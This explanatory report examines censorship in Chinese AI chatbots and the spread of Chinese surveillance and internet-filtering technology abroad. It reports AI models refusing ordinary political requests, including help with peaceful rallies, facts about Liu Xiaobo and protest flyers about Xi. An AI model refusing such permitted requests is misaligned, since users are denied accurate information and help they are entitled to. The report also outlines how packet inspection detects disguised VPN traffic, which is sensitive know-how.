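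All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. This difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so asking in English did not remove the censorship.

Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study compares models at particular moments and cannot prove that regulation caused the differences. They sent questions through the developers' programming interfaces, so their figures may not match what people experience in the apps. Changing the wording of a question might also change the result. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the averages are a poor guide to current products.

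### Tests of newer models

*CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, by the US government standards agency NIST, covers an open-weight model that Moonshot released in November 2025. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Independent replication would be useful because the US government is competing with China in AI, though the low English figure would hardly help an American campaign against Chinese models.

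Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, found no such difference between languages. In 2025, it gave DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen over 100 prompts on about 30 topics for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. Answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Chinese. When DeepSeek listed Chinese Nobel laureates, the whole answer vanished as the name "Liu" began to appear.

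The two results may be compatible. Reporters Without Borders tested live services, and Ablove and colleagues found that filters on such services blocked nearly as many questions in English as in Chinese. Censorship trained into the model itself can vary much more by language. But the tests used different models and questions, so this explanation is a guess.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with political requests, changing only whether each request was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. Their refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and they often refused to help with peaceful pro-government rallies. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly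 removed calls to collective action more readily than complaints. The chatbots were less selective, and also refused some criticism unrelated to organising.

A total refusal rate would not show this censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals across a broad range of subjects from July to September 2025. DeepSeek's rate was 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, lower than the 3.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but its refusals were concentrated on Chinese political subjects.

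### State rules, training text or caution

Training text affects a chatbot's answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for passages matching state-coordinated news. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent. Among documents naming political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

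They then trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, further on articles scripted by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. American chatbots show signs of the same influence. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English 84 percent of the time.

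Biased training text can therefore explain a flattering tone even if the state gave the developer no orders, but it is a poor explanation for refusals. American models also learn from Chinese state media, yet Pan and Xu found that these models almost never refused.

Pan and Xu offer another argument against censored training text as the explanation. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply less capable or more cautious overall. But this is weaker evidence than they imply. Chinese censors delete sensitive material and leave the rest, so a model trained on what remains would also do worst on the sensitive questions.

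Ordinary safety tuning is the more serious alternative explanation, because American models sometimes refuse political requests too. Osmonbekov describes how the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, tested ten commercial models, mostly American. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for five freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but produced all five about Donald Trump. Two other American models refused no requests.

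These results weaken one inference from Liu and colleagues' experiment. If an American model can refuse more often when a request concerns China, the same pattern in a Chinese model does not prove that Chinese rules are responsible. Liu and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of regulation. But caution about protest flyers doesn't explain why a chatbot would refuse to say who Liu Xiaobo was.

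State rules are almost certainly the main cause of the filters. Companies have no obvious commercial reason to erase a correct answer about who leads China, and the CAC publicly credits its own campaign with making filters stricter. The evidence is weaker that state rules caused the refusals built into the models. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in Pan and Xu's test that predates the interim measures, refused least, but its academic origins could also explain that. State pressure is still the most likely cause of most of these refusals, because they closely follow Chinese taboos.

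### Chinese models in other countries

Chinese censorship used to affect foreigners mainly when they used Chinese platforms. Open-weight models have changed this, because the best of them are Chinese. When NIST tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it beat OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on seven of eight benchmarks, though it trailed the leading American models overall. A foreign company that wants to run a strong model on its own machines therefore has a good reason to choose a Chinese one.

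Customers may never learn which model they are using. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. They also found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Censorship can therefore affect nonpolitical products and questions.

Running the model elsewhere removes the original company's filters, but some restrictions remain. *R1dacted* (2025) investigated "local censorship", meaning censorship within DeepSeek's R1 model itself. Liu and colleagues found the extra refusals about China even among open-weight models.

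It is less clear how easily developers can remove what remains. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports in *Guided Intelligence* that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove official narratives. Albergotti (2026) gives a more hopeful example in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. A DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model that researchers distilled from it (trained on its outputs) said that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". Removal seems possible for developers who look for the problem, but a company building a customer service bot has little reason to test its answers about Xinjiang.

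The risk is probably greatest for people who use these models in Chinese, including the diaspora. Based on NIST's figures, the effect appears much smaller in English, at least for Kimi K2 Thinking, but those figures may not apply to newer models.

Freedom House's 2026 global report has one sentence on the subject. In it, Vesteinsson writes that concerns persist about how AI models "can reinforce censorship practices of authoritarian regimes", and names Russia and China. The report gives no example or measurement, although Pan and Xu had published their measurements eight months earlier.

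## The spread of Chinese surveillance and censorship systems abroad

Chinese chatbots reach other countries mainly because people there choose to download them. Freedom House's older and larger claim is that the Chinese government deliberately teaches and equips other governments to control their own internet users. *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018), the main essay of that year's *Freedom on the Net*, made this claim and warned that Beijing was taking steps to "propagate its model abroad". It covers seminars for foreign officials, sales of telecoms networks, sales of AI surveillance, and foreign laws that resemble Chinese ones. The quality of the evidence varies greatly across these four topics.

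### The counts of 2018

The printed edition of Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* has a table of the countries involved, covering events from January 2017 until publication in late 2018. Freedom House assessed 65 countries that year.

| Channel | What Freedom House counted | Countries | Of which rated Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Officials or media figures whom China hosted for weeks-long seminars | 36 | 2 |
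| Networks | Internet or mobile equipment that Chinese companies installed | 38 | 9 |
| AI surveillance | Monitoring systems or facial recognition that Chinese companies developed | 18 | 2 |
| Copied laws | Examples only | no count | – |

For each country, the table has either a dot or a blank in each of three columns. It sets no minimum size for a project and does not identify the deal or seminar behind each dot, so one city's cameras can count as much as a national system. Of the 65 countries, 57 have at least one dot, so having one does little to distinguish a country from the others. Dots in all three columns are more informative, and seven countries have them: Kenya, Pakistan, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Venezuela, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

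The network column is the weakest evidence for the export of repression. It includes Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which bought Chinese equipment because it was cheap and worked. Shahbaz's main worry about networks is that Chinese intelligence agencies could read the traffic. The essay cites reports from January 2018, which China denied, that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent confidential data to Shanghai every day for five years. If true, the reports are evidence of espionage against African governments, but not of how those governments treated their citizens.

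The AI column fits the claim better, though Shahbaz overstates what it shows. The essay cites the 18 countries as evidence that Chinese firms had equipped governments "that lack respect for human rights", but the table includes Germany and Armenia, which Freedom House rated Free, and only five of the 18 were rated Not Free.

### Seminars and copied laws

Some of the seminars were about controlling speech. In November 2017 China held a two-week course on "cyberspace management" for officials from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of overseas infrastructure projects. The visitors toured a company whose products included tools for monitoring negative public opinion in real time and guiding opinion in a "positive" direction.

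Other seminars look more like ordinary public diplomacy. Senior media staff from Thailand learned about "the Chinese Dream", and a group from the Philippines heard about new media and socialist journalism. Freedom House's count of 36 countries covers both kinds of seminar, so it is unknown how many of those countries sent officials who learned to censor. Shahbaz admits that it is often unclear what happened at the seminars.

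Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law is the best example of a copied law. Vietnamese officials attended a training in April 2017, and Shahbaz says the law introduced the following year "closely mimics" China's. The resemblance makes borrowing likely, but Vietnam is also a one-party communist state with its own reasons to want such a law, and its officials could have read China's law without attending the training.

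The evidence for Shahbaz's African examples is weaker. He writes that increased activity by Chinese companies and officials "preceded" restrictive laws in Uganda and Tanzania, but the table has no dot for training in Uganda and omits Tanzania. China was also not the only model. Shahbaz credits Russia with pioneering rules that treat popular social media users as media outlets, a version of which Egypt later adopted.

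### One sale, from the loan to the control room

In April 2019, The New York Times investigated the ECU-911 surveillance system in Ecuador, one of the 18 countries. Ecuador began installing the system in 2011, with Chinese loans and without competitive bidding, and supplied oil in return. CEIEC, a Chinese state-controlled company, and Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, built most of it. It grew to about 4,300 cameras, and police watched the footage in control rooms around the country.

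The system was meant to fight crime, which worried Ecuadoreans, but the Times found that the footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency. The agency had a record of following and intimidating opponents of Rafael Correa, the president at the time. One critic of the government had a police camera outside his home.

In this case the buyer held the data, and its own agencies decided what to do with it. Zimbabwe's agreement with the Chinese company CloudWalk went further. Shahbaz reports that Zimbabwe was to send biometric data on millions of its people to China, where CloudWalk would use it to train software to recognise darker-skinned faces. Citizens had no say in this. The data would be part of what Zimbabwe gave in exchange for its surveillance system, and CloudWalk would have a better product to sell elsewhere. Because Shahbaz describes only what the two sides had agreed to do,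 Zimbabwe's dot in the AI column is weak evidence that a working system existed in 2018.

Contracts and camera locations do not prove political abuse. Better evidence would be a watch list that includes opposition politicians, a log of the people officers searched for, or a court file in which police explain how they found a protester. Governments rarely publish these records, so researchers depend heavily on leaks.

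### Myanmar and the Geedge leak

At the end of May 2024, Myanmar's military government began blocking VPNs, which people had used to reach Facebook and independent news since the 2021 coup. This crackdown brought Myanmar level with China in Freedom House's ranking. Freedom House attributed the blocking to new censorship technology in its 2024 global report, but did not name a supplier in that passage. Justice For Myanmar, an activist group that investigates the military's business partners, had already named the Chinese company Geedge Networks as the supplier in June 2024.

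In September 2025, journalists and researchers published findings from more than 100,000 leaked internal Geedge documents. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, says in a summary of the leak that Fang Binxing, an architect of China's Great Firewall, co-founded Geedge. The documents show that Geedge supplied Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, hardware and software installed in an internet provider's network. According to Internet in Myanmar's *Inside Myanmar's Digital Walls*, it performs deep packet inspection, which means it examines the contents of data packets as well as their addresses. A VPN encrypts what its user is reading, but the way it opens a connection, or the size and timing of its packets, can still reveal that a VPN is in use. The gateway can then block or slow that connection without affecting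 other traffic. A second product, Cyber Narrator, shows operators the country's traffic on a dashboard.

Machine learning can help recognise disguised VPN traffic, though fixed rules can also do much of this. The Geedge case is good evidence that Chinese censorship technology is spreading, but weaker evidence that AI is spreading.

Independent measurements are consistent with the leak. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), whose volunteers test what sites and tools work inside their countries, found that access to Psiphon, a popular circumvention tool, was "highly limited" in Myanmar from June 2024 to March 2025. Geedge had started work there in 2023, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The measurements don't show which machine blocked a given connection, but Geedge's system is a much better explanation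 than coincidence, because it could block such tools and was installed shortly before the blocking began.

The system can also follow one person's traffic and locate a mobile phone in real time. Myanmar Internet, a digital rights project, says 33.4 million internet users are exposed to it. In Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China's Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling the military's "digital terror campaign"*, a spokesperson said that Geedge was helping the junta to track down, torture and kill activists, and might be aiding and abetting those crimes. The leak supports the claim that Geedge gave the junta the means to find people, but tying Geedge to a particular arrest or death would require police or military records.

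The leak also bears on whether the Chinese state is behind such exports. Geedge works closely with the MESA Lab, a Chinese research group with more than ten years of work on network filtering. InterSecLab, a digital security group that wrote a 76-page analysis of the documents, argues that Geedge's customers therefore also benefit from the lab's continuing research. Lantern's summary of the analysis says that governments can now buy a national firewall, which once took years of engineering to build. State-backed research clearly helped to create the product, but that doesn't show that anyone in the Chinese leadership directed the sales, because a company with a good product and willing customers would have its own reasons to sell.

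### What studies of the trade found

The leak covers one company and four foreign customers. Two research projects tried to describe the whole market.

The political scientist Steven Feldstein compiled the AI Global Surveillance Index, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2019. He found that 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei alone supplying at least 50, and American companies supplied 32. About half of advanced democracies used the technology, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Feldstein worked from public sources, mostly news reports, and recorded whether a country had the technology without distinguishing lawful from abusive use. Wealthy democracies have more to spend and a freer press to report the purchases, which may partly explain their higher recorded rate.

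The 2023 working paper *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, came closer to testing Freedom House's claim. They collected technology export deals from 2008 to 2021 and found 201 Chinese deals for facial recognition, against 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. These imports also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions.

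The economists did not find the same pattern in China's exports of other advanced technologies, which rules out the possibility that Chinese firms simply sell everything to poor autocracies. They did not find it in American AI exports either, so the pattern can't be explained by AI appealing to autocrats whoever makes it.

The result does not establish that the cameras weakened institutions. A government that fears protest may buy cameras and rig elections in the same year, and it might have rigged the elections without the cameras. The data also count a small pilot the same as a national contract, and they include only announced deals. Such a database would have missed almost all of Geedge's business, along with other secret sales.

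*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same four economists, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the firms that supplied it later innovated more and were more likely to export. Domestic repression can therefore strengthen Chinese exporters even if Beijing does not plan to spread repression abroad.

### Who drives the trade

Most criticism of the export claim concerns the word "export", which suggests that China takes the initiative. Pakistan's firewall is the critics' best example. The Pakistani government first used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and turned to Geedge in 2023 after Sandvine left. Geedge reused some of Sandvine's hardware. Pakistan evidently wanted to filter its internet and was willing to buy the equipment from a company in a democracy.

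Global Voices and Lantern both link Sandvine's departure to US sanctions, but the US government did not blacklist Sandvine until February 2024, so the pressure in 2023 must have taken some other form. Lantern concludes that Chinese sellers fill the gap when Western ones leave. One country is limited evidence for a general rule, but the case suggests that restrictions on Western companies achieve little when a Chinese competitor is ready to replace them.

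This also shows the limits of the argument from demand. Global Voices reports that Geedge improved Pakistan's ability to detect and block circumvention tools. A government can want a better firewall for years without being able to build one. Demand explains why Pakistan sought the technology, but what the government could then do to its citizens depended on which systems it could buy.

Western companies also remain involved in the Chinese trade. The French group Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies*. Geedge used Thales software to manage licences, for example to switch off its product when a subscription ended. Thales said it had nothing to do with the surveillance functions. That is probably true in a narrow sense, but Geedge still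 used the software to make customers pay for those functions.

Beijing rejects the accusation. In 2018 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, called Freedom House's claims "without basis, unprofessional, irresponsible", the German broadcaster DW reported. President Xi had told foreign political parties in December 2017 that China would not export its model or ask others to copy it. Shahbaz relies on a speech from two months earlier, in which Xi offered China's path as "a new option for other countries". But Shahbaz added the words "including its management of the internet", and the quoted passage is about development and independence in general.

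The denial is hard to reconcile with the seminar on cyberspace management, where the hosts showed foreign officials how to monitor public opinion. It is more credible if it means only that China has no grand plan. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in Foreign Affairs in 2019 that China was making the world safer for autocracies but was not determined to spread its own system. Her account fits the evidence better than Shahbaz's description of an "existential threat" to the open internet. Chinese firms sell to almost anyone, the state often lends the money or provides the research, and the governments that buy usually wanted more control already.

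Freedom House later gave more weight to governments' demand for surveillance tools. In its 2019 global report, it found that 40 of 65 countries had advanced programmes for monitoring social media. It counted governments that used such tools regardless of who supplied them, though it still called China a leader in developing and exporting them.

### The draft export controls of 2026

Beijing has a legal instrument for stopping such sales, a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the July 2025 version. On 16 October 2026, 商务部 (2026), China's commerce ministry, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any of the 40 abroad.

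The AI entries fall into four groups: large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. 荣 (2026) describes many of the details in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese news magazine. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and of high-performance agents built for defence or sensitive government work. It would restrict exports of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best. It would also ban exports of software that writes malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps find security flaws.

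Neither the ministry's announcement nor the Chinese coverage of it mentions facial recognition, video surveillance or internet filtering. The information-processing group is described in the least detail and could include these technologies, but this would make little difference to most sales. In 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news site, a ministry spokesperson says that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. A company could therefore keep selling finished cameras to a foreign police force even if the technology behind them were on the list.

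The draft might cover newer surveillance systems that run a very large language model on a foreign government's own computers. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, installing a restricted model abroad would count as a technology export, but access through an app or a programming interface would not, so a foreign police force could still query a model in China. The draft also exempts technology already published as open source, so it would not stop the spread of open-weight chatbots that carry Chinese censorship abroad.

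The ministry says it wants to keep AI under control and stop attackers from misusing it. 荣 links the draft to Manus, a Chinese-built agent whose developer moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by the American company Meta, but Beijing blocked the deal. Both explanations concern China's own security and its lead in technology, and neither involves the buyer's human rights record.
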